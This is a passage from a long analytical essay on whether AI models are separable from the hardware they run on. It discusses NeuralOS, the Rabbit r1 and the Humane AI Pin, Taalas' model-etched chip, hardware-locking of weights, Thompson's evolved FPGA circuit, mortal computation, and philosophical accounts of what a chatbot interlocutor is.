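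NeuralOS also has no clear line between the system and its applications. Rivard and colleagues spliced footage of the game Doom into recordings of the desktop, along with invented double-clicks on a Doom icon. The network learned to launch, play and close the game, although nobody had installed it on the computer that supplied the recordings.

In NeuralOS, the windows, the applications and the memory of what the user has done are all learned. However, the networks ran on an Nvidia H100, at 18 frames a second, and like any program on such a chip they needed a driver and an ordinary operating system. The ordinary operating system still controls the real files, so deleting a folder in NeuralOS doesn't delete a real one. Rivard and colleagues consider this an advantage, because AI agents could practise using a computer there without doing any damage.

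Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, hope to go further and "make the model itself the running computer". An ordinary computer has separate parts for calculation, memory, and input and output. A neural computer would combine them in a single learned state, h, which changes at each step t:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, u_t)

x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)

Here x is what the screen shows and u is what the user does. The network F combines these with the previous state to produce a new state, and G generates the next screen from it. The second line has "~" instead of "=" because G gives a probability for each possible screen, and the computer samples one.

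The prototypes are video generators. One learned from about 1,100 hours of recorded command-line sessions, in which people type instructions as text, and another from recordings of a desktop. With special training, the desktop version placed the cursor correctly 98.7 percent of the time. The command-line version solved only 4 of 100 simple arithmetic problems, which raised the question of whether such a machine computes or only generates images that look like computing.

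When Zhuge and colleagues changed the prompts, the score rose to 83 percent. They do not take this as evidence that the model had learned arithmetic. About half of the captions in its arithmetic training data contained the correct answer, and a detailed prompt can supply the answer or a strong hint. The model may therefore have been displaying a result computed elsewhere. The experiments also used recorded actions, so the prototypes never had to respond to a live user whose next action depended on what the prototype had just drawn.

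Zhuge and colleagues say a complete neural computer must be able in principle to carry out any computation, users must be able to program it for any task, and its behaviour must stay the same unless someone deliberately reprograms it. It must also offer advantages over ordinary computers. An ordinary computer keeps programs and data separate, so using a spreadsheet doesn't change the spreadsheet program. If one learned state holds both, ordinary use might gradually change how the machine works. Zhuge and colleagues list controlled updates and the reliable reuse of skills among the unsolved problems.

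Even if all of this worked, it would join only the model and the operating system, and a claim of unity also includes the hardware. The weights would still be a file that anyone with a copy and a suitable GPU could run, so a learned operating system is no more tied to its hardware than a chatbot is.

### Devices that depend on a server

In 2024 the company Rabbit sold the r1, a small device with a camera and a touchscreen, as an AI companion. That spring Android Authority (2024) reported that the r1's whole interface seemed to be a single Android app, which its journalists had copied to an ordinary Pixel phone. According to BGR's *The Buzzy New Rabbit r1 Is Basically Just An Android Phone*, the home screen filled only a small part of the phone's display, but the assistant answered a question just as it would have on an r1. The journalists had in effect run a replacement test, changing the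 device but keeping the same app and servers.

Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, replied that the "rabbit r1 is not an Android app". In the statement that Android Authority published, he said the product ran in the cloud with a heavily modified version of Android and changes to the firmware. He said a copied app without "the proper OS and Cloud endpoints" could not reach the service.

The journalists had never disputed that the assistant needed Rabbit's servers. The claim about the modified Android was more open to question, because the copied app had just reached the service without it. Android Central's *The Rabbit R1 makes the Humane AI Pin look amazing* describes the app working briefly before Rabbit seemingly blocked the phone, and Lyu confirmed the block, according to Digital Trends. The phone now failed the test it had passed earlier because Rabbit had changed who was allowed to connect.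 The assistant could still run without an r1, and neither the phone nor the model needed to change for the test result to change.

The test was short and mainly involved asking questions, so other features might have relied on the special firmware. But it showed that the answers came from Rabbit's servers and that a different device could replace the r1. The r1 can also run without Rabbit's software. In *The Rabbit R1 is too cute to be e-waste*, Belshaw describes installing a version of Android 14 on one.

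The AI Pin, a wearable assistant from Humane, is the opposite case, because owners kept the device but lost the servers. Humane released it in April 2024 for $699. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy Humane's AI technology and hire its staff, but not to continue the product, as Nolan (2025) reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*. PC Gamer's *The $699 'AI pin' that launched less than a year ago* gives the cutoff as noon Pacific time on 28 February, after which the pins could no longer connect to Humane's servers, make calls, send messages or answer questions. Humane told customers that they could still use "offline features like battery level" (quoted by Willison, 2025).

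The Pin's microphone, processor and battery worked as well after the servers shut down as before, but from the customer's point of view, nearly everything that made it an assistant had been on those servers. The Pin was a joint product, since one company had designed the device, its software and the service to work together. The company still sold some of these parts separately and left customers with the rest.

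The shutdown shows that the Pin needed Humane's servers, but it doesn't show whether the service required that particular device. The service might have worked well through a phone, as Rabbit's did.

An owner can run part of this test by disconnecting the device from the internet. If the home-care device that listens for emergencies stops responding, at least one essential part of the system is outside the device. If it keeps working, the model is probably inside, but it may be an ordinary file in the device's storage that the manufacturer can replace overnight.

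### A chip that holds one model

Taalas' first chip, the HC1, is a much stronger case. The company has kept some details secret, but two Taalas executives explain the main steps fairly clearly in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

Taalas starts with the published weights of Llama 3.1 8B and compresses them to 3 or 6 bits each. It then turns them into a wiring pattern, which the factory builds into the chip as mask ROM, a kind of memory that cannot be rewritten. Chips for different models differ in only two layers of metal. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives the total number of layers as more than 100. Taalas says it can go from new weights to working cards in about two months.

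On a GPU, the weights have to be moved from memory to the arithmetic units for every new token. Taalas' HC1 chip does the multiplication where the weights are stored. Bajic, the company's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication. He did not explain how, but said the method was fully digital.

The chip also has rewritable memory, called SRAM. It holds the intermediate results for the current conversation, which differ from one user to the next. It can also hold low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. If W is a fixed matrix of weights and x is its input, an adapter adds a correction:

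Wx + B(Ax)

The matrices A and B are much smaller than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W.

An adapter can change how the model on an HC1 chip behaves, even though the eight billion numbers in the chip's wiring are fixed. Two identical chips could give noticeably different answers if, for example, one had an adapter trained to write legal letters and the other had one trained to talk to children. SiliconANGLE's description of a finished chip as running the model it was built for "and nothing else" is therefore true of the numbers in the wiring, but not of the adapter. Identifying what a machine is running requires knowing which adapter it is using as well as which chip it contains.

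Taalas says that the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, almost ten times as many as its fastest competitor, using a tenth of the power. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens a second from Taalas' public demonstration, so the speed seems believable, but it also reports finding no independent benchmarks. The comparison with other chips also leaves out quality, since a competitor running a less compressed version of Llama is doing a harder job.

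A disadvantage of building a model into a chip is that models go out of date. Meta released Llama 3.1 in the middle of 2024, so the model was already old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. A model stored as a file can be replaced in an afternoon, but a factory has to make a new HC1, which takes two months. Paresh Kharya, Taalas' vice president of products, argues that the cost of a new chip is small, since training a model costs about 100 times as much as having a chip made for it. That may be reasonable for a company that trains its own models, but someone who downloads a model for free has no training cost to compare with the cost of the chip.

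AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), citing AMD's quarterly report, gives the price as about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD wants to put Taalas' chips in the same racks as its own GPUs, but it has not given a date for the first products, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026). The purchase will make the joint-product reading fit better, because a single company will own more of the parts, but it does not change which models an HC1 can run.

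### The chip needs the model more than the model needs the chip

An HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, but the model can also run on many other machines. heise online points out that a compressed version runs, though very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card.

The test for the fixed-model reading therefore gives a different result in each direction. This asymmetry is also a problem for the factorial design, which needs scores for two models on each of two chips. A tester could run Llama on an HC1 and a GPU, and a second model on the GPU, but could not run the second model on the HC1. Without that fourth score, the tester cannot calculate an interaction. The missing score shows that the chip is specialised, but not whether Llama works better on it than on other hardware.

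The copy on the HC1 also differs slightly from the published one because its weights are rounded. The original weights take up 16 bits each, while those on the HC1 take up 3 or 6. A 3-bit weight can have only eight different values. If these run from −0.35 to 0.35 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. A 6-bit weight can have 64 values, and over the same range 0.137 becomes about 0.139. Taalas uses its own number format, so its actual values will be different, but this kind of rounding affects billions of weights.

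A tester who compares an HC1 with a GPU running the original weights is therefore changing both the weights and the chip. If the answers differ, the compression is probably the main reason. To measure the chip's effect, the tester would have to run Taalas' compressed weights on the GPU. Only the small rounding differences described in the previous section should then remain. It is still unclear how much the original and the HC1 copy differ on difficult tasks. Most users might never notice a difference in casual conversation, but a hospital that had tested the original for summarising patients' records would need to repeat the tests on the HC1.

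### Locking a model to a device

A company can also tie a model to hardware without building a special chip. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) studied ways to do this when a thief has stolen the weights but not the approved device. A hospital, for example, might want a diagnostic model to work only on one particular scanner.

They call the weaker kind of protection soft locking. The stolen model still runs on other hardware, but slowly or badly. One method relies on pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero so that chips with the right circuits can run it faster. Clifford and colleagues gave the model extra training with two goals, described by this formula:

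loss = L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

L measures how badly the model performs, p₁ is the approved level of pruning, and p₂ is a forbidden level. The first term pushes the model to do well at p₁. The second pushes its errors at p₂ towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how strongly this second term counts. An image classifier trained in this way was right 93 percent of the time in its approved form. Removing a quarter of its weights cut its accuracy to about 10 percent, no better than guessing among the ten possible labels.

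A determined thief can often get around this. When the forbidden level was 50 percent pruning, retraining restored most of the accuracy after about five passes through the data. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights helped a great deal. The thief could also imitate the missing circuits in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, but the model was still usable.

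Hard locking is meant to make the model useless on any other hardware. The device measures some property of itself, and software turns this fingerprint into a key that encrypts the weights. The device stores only the encrypted weights. Each time the model starts, the device takes the measurement again, recreates the key and decrypts the weights in working memory. Clifford and colleagues examined three fingerprints.

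| Fingerprint | What the device measures | What it identifies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The number of clock cycles needed for a long series of additions | The design of the chip | Few possible values |
| Rounding | Tiny errors in a series of matrix calculations | The GPU model and software version | Changes after a software update |
| Start-up memory | The pattern in SRAM when the power comes on | A product family, a model or a single chip | Needs correction for noise |

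The RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000 use the same chip design and had the same clock fingerprint, so a lock based on that fingerprint would accept either card. Zhang and colleagues also could not tell the two cards apart using a model's outputs.

The start-up pattern is an example of a physical unclonable function, a property that varies from chip to chip because no manufacturing process is perfect. Each SRAM cell has two halves that are designed to be identical but differ slightly. These differences usually make the cell start at the same value, 0 or 1, each time the power comes on. Across thousands of cells, the values form a pattern that even the manufacturer cannot deliberately reproduce in another chip. A few cells start unpredictably, so the software has to correct for them before using the pattern as a key.

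How well a lock works depends mainly on how many keys a thief would have to try. The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, which allows about a million keys. At one second per attempt, a single computer could try them all in twelve days. It could probably go much faster, because only correctly decrypted weights cluster around zero, so a quick check of the values is enough to recognize the right key. Clifford and colleagues therefore transform the weights before encrypting them, so that every wrong key also produces plausible weights and the thief has to run each candidate model on test data. The start-up pattern allows too many keys for a thief to try them all.

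Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods provides security on its own. The methods do not protect against someone who has the approved device and the skill to examine it while it is running, because the real weights are then in its memory.

A model can be separated from its chip even when it is encrypted with a key derived from that chip's start-up pattern. The pattern depends on chance variations in manufacturing, so the stored file is useless anywhere else. But the model already worked before the developer added this lock, and the device recovers the ordinary weights every time it starts. Someone with access to the decrypted weights could copy them to another machine in a few minutes. If the developer deleted the original and the device was then destroyed before anyone made a copy, the model would be lost because the device held the only copy.

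## Computation that cannot be moved to another device

The best candidates for the inseparable reading are systems that learned by using the quirks of one device, so their settings never worked properly on any other. An encrypted model does not fit this reading, because a competent team with full access could still copy it.

### A circuit that evolved on one chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that no engineer designed. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the 64-by-64 grid of cells on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a memory that sets its wiring. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its neighbours and pass signals on. A string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells computed and how they connected.

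Thompson (1995) had already observed that in such chips there is "often no clear distinction between software and hardware". The string is a file, like a set of weights, but loading it creates a physical circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task trivial by letting the circuit time the input. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while the 1 kHz tone repeats every thousandth of a second. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

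He started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the real chip. A tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and the score was

fitness = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|.

Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst, and each sum covers the five bursts of one tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, and Thompson chose them so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from recombining the better strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

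The best of the random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output was steady and correct for both tones. Some of the waveforms along the way "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers normally keep the transistors in the cells fully on or fully off, but the score did not reward this, and the evolved circuit used the voltages in between.

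Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. He expected to be able to ignore about half of the circuit, because it had no wired path to the output. A program then froze cells at a constant value, one at a time, and left each one frozen if the score did not change. He could not freeze the remaining 32 cells without harming performance, and several of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing most of those caused only stray pulses or a short delay. But one cell in the bottom right corner was essential, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells act on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields. A diagram of the cells and wires therefore leaves out part of how the circuit works.

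### What happened when the circuit moved

Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there. Evolving the population for another 100 generations, 2 percent of the original number, restored perfect performance.

The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output sometimes jumped to the wrong voltage. The circuit had no clock, so it could only measure time by the speed of its own electrical processes, which varies with temperature.

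On another chip of the same model, the circuit also worked less well. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) report a more drastic failure on modern chips. They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that should pulse at a set frequency, and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third pulsed at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. On the original chip the frequency varied by up to 100 Hz, far too little to explain the change, so the oscillator clearly fails the replacement test.

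Whitley and colleagues also built an oscillator by hand, connecting the cells in a simple chain. It ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. That range of nearly 6 percent shows that chips of the same model differ, but a design can tolerate the difference. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* notes that physical unclonable functions, the fingerprints that can lock a model to a chip, rely on the same variation. Such a lock uses the variation only to protect the weights, whereas an evolved circuit uses it for some of its computation.

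Thompson thought that evolution could also remove the dependence. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's quirks would score badly. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) presents a strategy of this kind, and Whitley and colleagues describe the equipment Thompson built for it, the Evolvatron. When he let the old population evolve further on five chips at the limits of the permitted conditions, it became fairly robust in four of five cases.

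In a later experiment, the score rewarded circuits for working on many chips, and the circuits also received a 6 MHz clock signal that they could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. An ordinary logic diagram describes it completely, and a digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the real circuit. Whether a computation is tied to one device may therefore depend as much on how it was learned as on what the device is made of.

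Thompson's original circuit is probably the best-known case of computation tied to its hardware, but it doesn't satisfy the inseparable reading as stated. Its 1,800 bits of settings do not work properly on other devices, but its behaviour is easy to reproduce, since any circuit with a clock can tell the two tones apart. Anyone who claims that a system cannot be moved should specify whether they mean its settings or its behaviour.

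### Why give up copying

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton argues for mortal computation, suggesting that this kind of dependence may be worth having. Kleiner quotes him as saying that the learned settings "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Hinton explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing so that people can run exactly the same model on different machines. The model therefore survives when any one machine breaks.

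The energy goes partly into making each digit reliable. To multiply two 16-bit numbers in the obvious way, a digital chip forms 256 one-bit products and adds them up, using transistors that switch fully on or off. An analog chip can store a weight as a conductance G, which measures how easily current flows through a component, and represent an input as a voltage V. The current is then the product GV. If several such components feed one wire, the currents add up without any further work:

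I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

Manufacturing could also become cheaper, because the components would not all have to be alike. Training would adapt the weights to the components in each device.

Standard training is difficult here because it needs an accurate model of the hardware to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm doesn't need such a model. It runs the network once on real data and once on false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for the real data and low for the false. These adjustments use only the layer's own activity, so an unknown component between two layers doesn't prevent training. However, Hinton tested the algorithm on ordinary digital computers, so his results don't show how well it works on irregular hardware.

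In an invented example with two weights, a chip should compute x₁ − x₂, but each of its two components has a defect that multiplies its signal by an unknown factor. The factors are 1.2 and 0.8 on chip A, and 0.9 and 1.1 on chip B. Training on chip A finds the weights 0.83 and −1.25, which cancel its defects. The table gives the outputs for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.7, where the correct answer is 0.30.

| Weights | Output on chip A | Output on chip B |
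|---|---|---|
| 0.83 and −1.25, trained on chip A | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| 1 and −1, ignoring the defects | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Fitting the weights closely to chip A has made them worse for chip B. The trained weights give the correct output on chip A, but on chip B their output has the wrong sign. The untrained weights are inaccurate on both chips, though their output always has the right sign.

### Training a successor

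Hinton proposes distillation to deal with the failure of a device. Instead of copying the old device's weights, a new device receives the same inputs and adjusts its own weights, which suit its own defects, until its outputs match those of the old one.

Matching probabilities works better than matching only the final answers. Suppose the home-care device that listens for emergencies hears a thud and gives a probability of 60 percent to a fall, 35 percent to a dropped object and 5 percent to a door. The label "fall" would hide the fact that a dropped object was more than half as likely. If pᵢ is the old device's probability for outcome i and qᵢ the new device's, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

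−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

For a given p, it is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Distillation is slow compared with copying a file. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits, and the full list of probabilities, at 8 bits each, carries up to about 8,000 bits. A model with seven billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has 112 billion bits of weights, so transferring that much would take at least 14 million examples, even with the full list of probabilities for each. A successor may need far less information to do the job well, but how much less depends on the task.

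The training examples also limit how closely the new device matches the old one. If no recording in the training set contains a fall with the television on, the two devices may handle that sound quite differently.

The successor can also be an ordinary digital model that learns from the old device's answers and that anyone can then copy. If the copy passes the replacement test, the AI system was separable from the old device, even though its weights were useless on any other device.

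### Machines that maintain themselves

Hinton treats mortality as a drawback to accept in exchange for cheap hardware. Ororbia and Friston give it a much larger role. They argue that intelligent behaviour depends on a system's effort to persist in surroundings that could destroy it, so human-like AI may require machines that can die.

Their informal definition of a mortal computer has five conditions. The machine has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and an internal model of how the two relate. It must stay in certain states to survive, for example by not overheating, and it has processes that keep it there. It perceives, learns and selects its structure by reducing free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between what its model predicts and what it senses. Its designers developed the hardware and software together to make all of this physically possible.

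None of these conditions directly rules out copying what the machine has learned. The last one describes joint design, which is closer to the joint-product reading. Ororbia and Friston hold that a mortal computer's software "has no meaning without the hardware", but some of their examples support this better than others. One is the homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, which tries out switch positions until certain quantities stay within range. Someone could write down the positions and set a second homeostat the same way. Whether the second would then be stable depends on how well the two machines match, which the definition doesn't specify. Another example, brain cells in a dish that learned to play the video game Pong, is much more convincing, because nobody knows how to read out all the connections and recreate them in a second dish.

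Ororbia and Friston also argue that a machine should compute where it stores its weights, because moving data between a processor and separate memory can use nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. This is a better reason to combine memory and processing than to give up copying. Taalas' HC1 multiplies where it stores its weights, but those weights are digital and also exist in a file. Only the additional energy saved by an analog, irregular device counts in favor of mortal computation.

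They also cite Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase one bit:

E ≥ k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum applies whether or not anyone can copy the machine, so it does not by itself give mortal computers an advantage.

### A definition based on reference operations

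Kleiner's definition deals more directly with copying. A computation is immortal if it consists of operations from some reference class, performed in a certain order, with the results of some used as inputs to others, and mortal otherwise. For a program, the reference class is the instruction set. Any system that can carry out an immortal computation must be able to carry out its reference operations.

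The obvious reference class for Thompson's circuit is the set of logical functions that the FPGA's cells offer. Some cells affected the circuit's behaviour without being wired to its output, so those functions and the wiring do not fully explain that behaviour. The circuit is therefore mortal relative to that class, because another chip with the same cells and wiring might not reproduce what it does.

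The definition does not restrict what can serve as a reference operation. "Telling 1 kHz from 10 kHz the way this circuit does" could therefore count as one, which would make the circuit immortal, and the same reasoning would make everything else immortal too. Kleiner seems to mean operations that a whole class of hardware carries out to a common specification, and the definition works only with that restriction.

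Kleiner also distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation could run on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, but the programmer doesn't know the whole computation. The unknown part is in the hardware, perhaps in connections that vary from device to device. On the ontic reading, some of the constraints on a Turing machine don't apply to the computation. For example, a Turing machine's next step depends only on its present state and the symbol it is reading, but the hardware might not follow any such rule.

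The choice between the epistemic and ontic readings makes a big difference to a claim of unity. On the epistemic reading, someone who measured the device well enough could write the computation down as a program and run it elsewhere, but on the ontic reading no amount of measurement would make this possible.

Kleiner considers both readings compatible with the assumption that immortal computations are a subclass of Turing computations. But the paper, whose main subject is consciousness, makes two more assumptions. One is that all programs are immortal, and the other is that a programmer can write any Turing computation as a program. Together they give

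Turing computations ⊂ programs ⊂ immortal computations ⊂ Turing computations.

This is only possible if the three classes are identical. A mortal computation then cannot be a Turing computation, which excludes the epistemic reading. Keeping that reading would require weakening an assumption, perhaps by counting a computation as immortal only if someone knows how to write it down. With these assumptions, the formal definition already presupposes one reading, so it cannot establish which reading fits a particular device.

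### Analog chips in practice

The weights on most analog neural-network chips are less closely tied to the hardware than Thompson's circuit was to its silicon. An analog in-memory chip stores weights as the conductances of tiny memory components and multiplies with them as described above. These conductances are set slightly inaccurately, reading them adds noise, and in some materials they drift over time. But the weights usually come from a digital file, so the chip holds an imperfect copy of an original that remains available, and an operator can check a conductance and write it again.

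The tie is closer when the training takes place on the device. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, introduced a method called physics-aware training and applied it to an optical system, an electronic circuit and a vibrating metal plate. The real device computes the output, and a digital model of the device estimates how the output would respond to a change in each setting. If w is a setting, y the output, L the error and η the size of the step, the method changes w by

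−η × (∂L/∂y) × (∂y/∂w),

where the first derivative uses the measured output and the second comes from the model.

In the two-weight example, the digital model could assume that both factors are 1. It would then be wrong about the size of every change but right about the direction. Because the error comes from chip A itself, training continues until A's answers are correct, with settings near 0.83 and −1.25. Training in a simulation with the same faulty model would end at 1 and −1, which would give wrong answers on chip A. The method therefore works with a fairly rough model of the device, but the settings it finds are fitted to that device and may work badly on another.

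*Training of physical neural networks*, a 2025 review in Nature by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, describes such systems as still limited to small laboratory demonstrations. It covers several training methods, some of which, like Hinton's, do not use the standard algorithm. None has yet matched the scale and performance of standard training on digital machines. The systems closest to mortal computation are therefore currently tiny compared with commercial language models.

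Companies that want to sell analog chips have a good reason to avoid mortality, because it would require them to train every chip separately, and a customer with 1,000 chips wants to load the same model on all of them. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel and colleagues at IBM and partner institutions adapted existing language models, including Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B, to analog hardware by training them further with noise and coarse rounding. With analog noise added, the adapted models performed about as well as ordinary models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values. They also ran on low-precision digital hardware.

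Training against varied errors is the same remedy as Thompson's use of ten chips. It pushes the weights towards values that work acceptably on every chip, like 1 and −1 in the example, rather than values that are perfect on only one. The model can then be copied to other chips, but it is less accurate on each chip than a model trained for that chip alone.

### Could a close enough measurement copy any device?

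A sceptic might object that no device is inseparable, because every device obeys the laws of physics, and someone who measured it closely enough could simulate it on a digital computer. The two-weight example supports this, since anyone who knows the factors of both chips can convert the weights by multiplying each by chip A's factor and dividing by chip B's. With the converted weights, 1.11 and −0.91, chip B returns the correct answer, 0.30.

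Thompson's circuit, which had only 32 working cells, shows how much harder this can be with real silicon. Later digital simulations with many different delays and stray capacitances never reproduced its behaviour, and neither did a version built from separate chips that imitated the cells and their relative delays. Sending an internal signal to an outside pin to measure it sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working. The timing seemed to depend on some small electrical effect in the chip, possibly a stray capacitance that slowly charged or discharged, but nobody identified it.

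These failures are evidence that simulation is hard in practice, but they do not show that a perfect simulation is impossible, since a better instrument might have found the missing effect. The noise in analog devices is also a general reason to think that a useful device can be simulated in principle. If an answer depended on a detail smaller than the noise, the device's answers would vary between repeated runs, and T(h), which measures that variation, would be large. A simulator therefore only has to capture details larger than the noise.

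A digital computer could reproduce the reliable behavior of a device even if small differences in the device grow quickly. Suppose an error doubles at every step. If a simulation starts with a measurement error of one part in a million, the error exceeds a tenth after 17 steps, and the simulation no longer follows the device. But noise of one part in a million makes two runs of the device itself diverge just as fast. The device reliably produces only a statistical pattern, and a digital computer with a source of random numbers could produce the same pattern.

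An AI system would therefore be inseparable from its hardware in principle only if no digital computer could approximate the hardware's useful behaviour, even statistically. This is close to Kleiner's ontic reading. Thompson's circuit and analog memory give no reason to believe that such hardware exists, though nobody has proved that it cannot.

A simulation has different thermodynamics from the device it simulates, since an ordinary computer uses extra energy moving data in and out of memory. Ororbia and Friston might raise this in reply, but the inseparable reading concerns behaviour, so energy counts only if the stated tolerance includes it. In some cases the tolerance should include it. For example, a server might perfectly reproduce the output of a hearing aid that relies on its own circuit's defects, but it would be no use to the wearer, who needs something that fits in an ear and runs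 for days on a small battery.

Practical inseparability is a matter of degree. It depends on the available instruments, time and money, and on whether the device still works. Suppose an analog version of the home-care device has spent two years learning the sounds of one person's flat. While it runs, the company can record its answers and train a successor to imitate them, even if nobody understands its circuits. If it breaks before anyone has done so, the company can no longer record its answers, and measuring the damaged chip may not recover what it had learned. If measurement fails, the knowledge is lost, even though the company could have saved it a week earlier, while the device still worked.

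## Whether the machine and the model are one individual

On the one-individual reading, the machine and the model together are the single thing that speaks, acts or thinks. Being impossible to copy does not by itself make a device an individual. Testing this reading requires a criterion for what counts as one speaker, and philosophers have recently proposed several for language models.

Most of these criteria don't require the speaker to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. So we can ask who is speaking without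 first settling whether anyone is conscious.

### Four candidates

Suppose someone spends an evening planning a garden with a chatbot. Chalmers considers four things that this person might be talking to.

| Candidate | What it is | When a different one takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights | When the developer changes the weights |
| Hardware instance | One machine running the model for a time | When another machine does the work |
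| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines | When the conversation switches to another model |
| Thread | A series of instances, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before | When a new conversation starts |

The virtual instance and the thread differ only if the model changes partway through a conversation. This happens in services that send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model.

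Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model as the speaker. The model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, and it does not change during a conversation. Its behavior also varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Chalmers prefers to identify the speaker with the thread. To explain how we could talk to something as insubstantial as a thread, he compares such virtual things to the shopping cart on a website, an example that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts. The cart runs on many machines around the world, yet customers can reliably put things in it and take them out.

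### The case against the hardware instance

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers has five criteria for a speaker. It should actually process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones a theory attributes to it. A machine in a data centre clearly meets the first criterion, but two premises in Chalmers's argument against the machine being the speaker imply that it fails others.

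The first premise is that several machines may serve one conversation. The garden planner's first message might go to a server in New York, the second to one in Texas and the third to one in California. If the planner talks to the same speaker throughout, that speaker can't be any one of the three servers. Even a single reply may involve more than one machine. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, notes that services often separate the processing of the user's text from the generation of the answer, because the two jobs have different requirements.

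The second premise is that one machine serves many conversations at once. The GPU running the conversation about the garden may also be running one in which a person is writing a sermon and another in which someone is writing an atheist pamphlet. If the GPU were the speaker, it would be arguing for and against God at the same time, and it would have no coherent set of beliefs. Treating all the company's servers together as the speaker would avoid the first problem, but that speaker would hold even more contradictory opinions.

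The first premise counts against the hardware only if one speaker lasts through the conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies this. In passages quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he calls the sense of a lasting companion the "persisting interlocutor illusion" and compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Detailed notes help each new doctor, but they do not turn the doctors into one person. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against Birch's view.

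Beckmann and Butlin report that Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness in such a system, if anything in it were conscious, would be a single pass through the weights or a physical implementation of the model. But a conscious server would not be the companion the user has in mind, so it wouldn't make the claim of unity true in the sense most users would mean.

Both premises also describe a way of running servers that language models don't require. Companies share processors among customers because processors are expensive. If a company gave each customer a separate machine, neither premise would hold.

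### Virtual instance or thread

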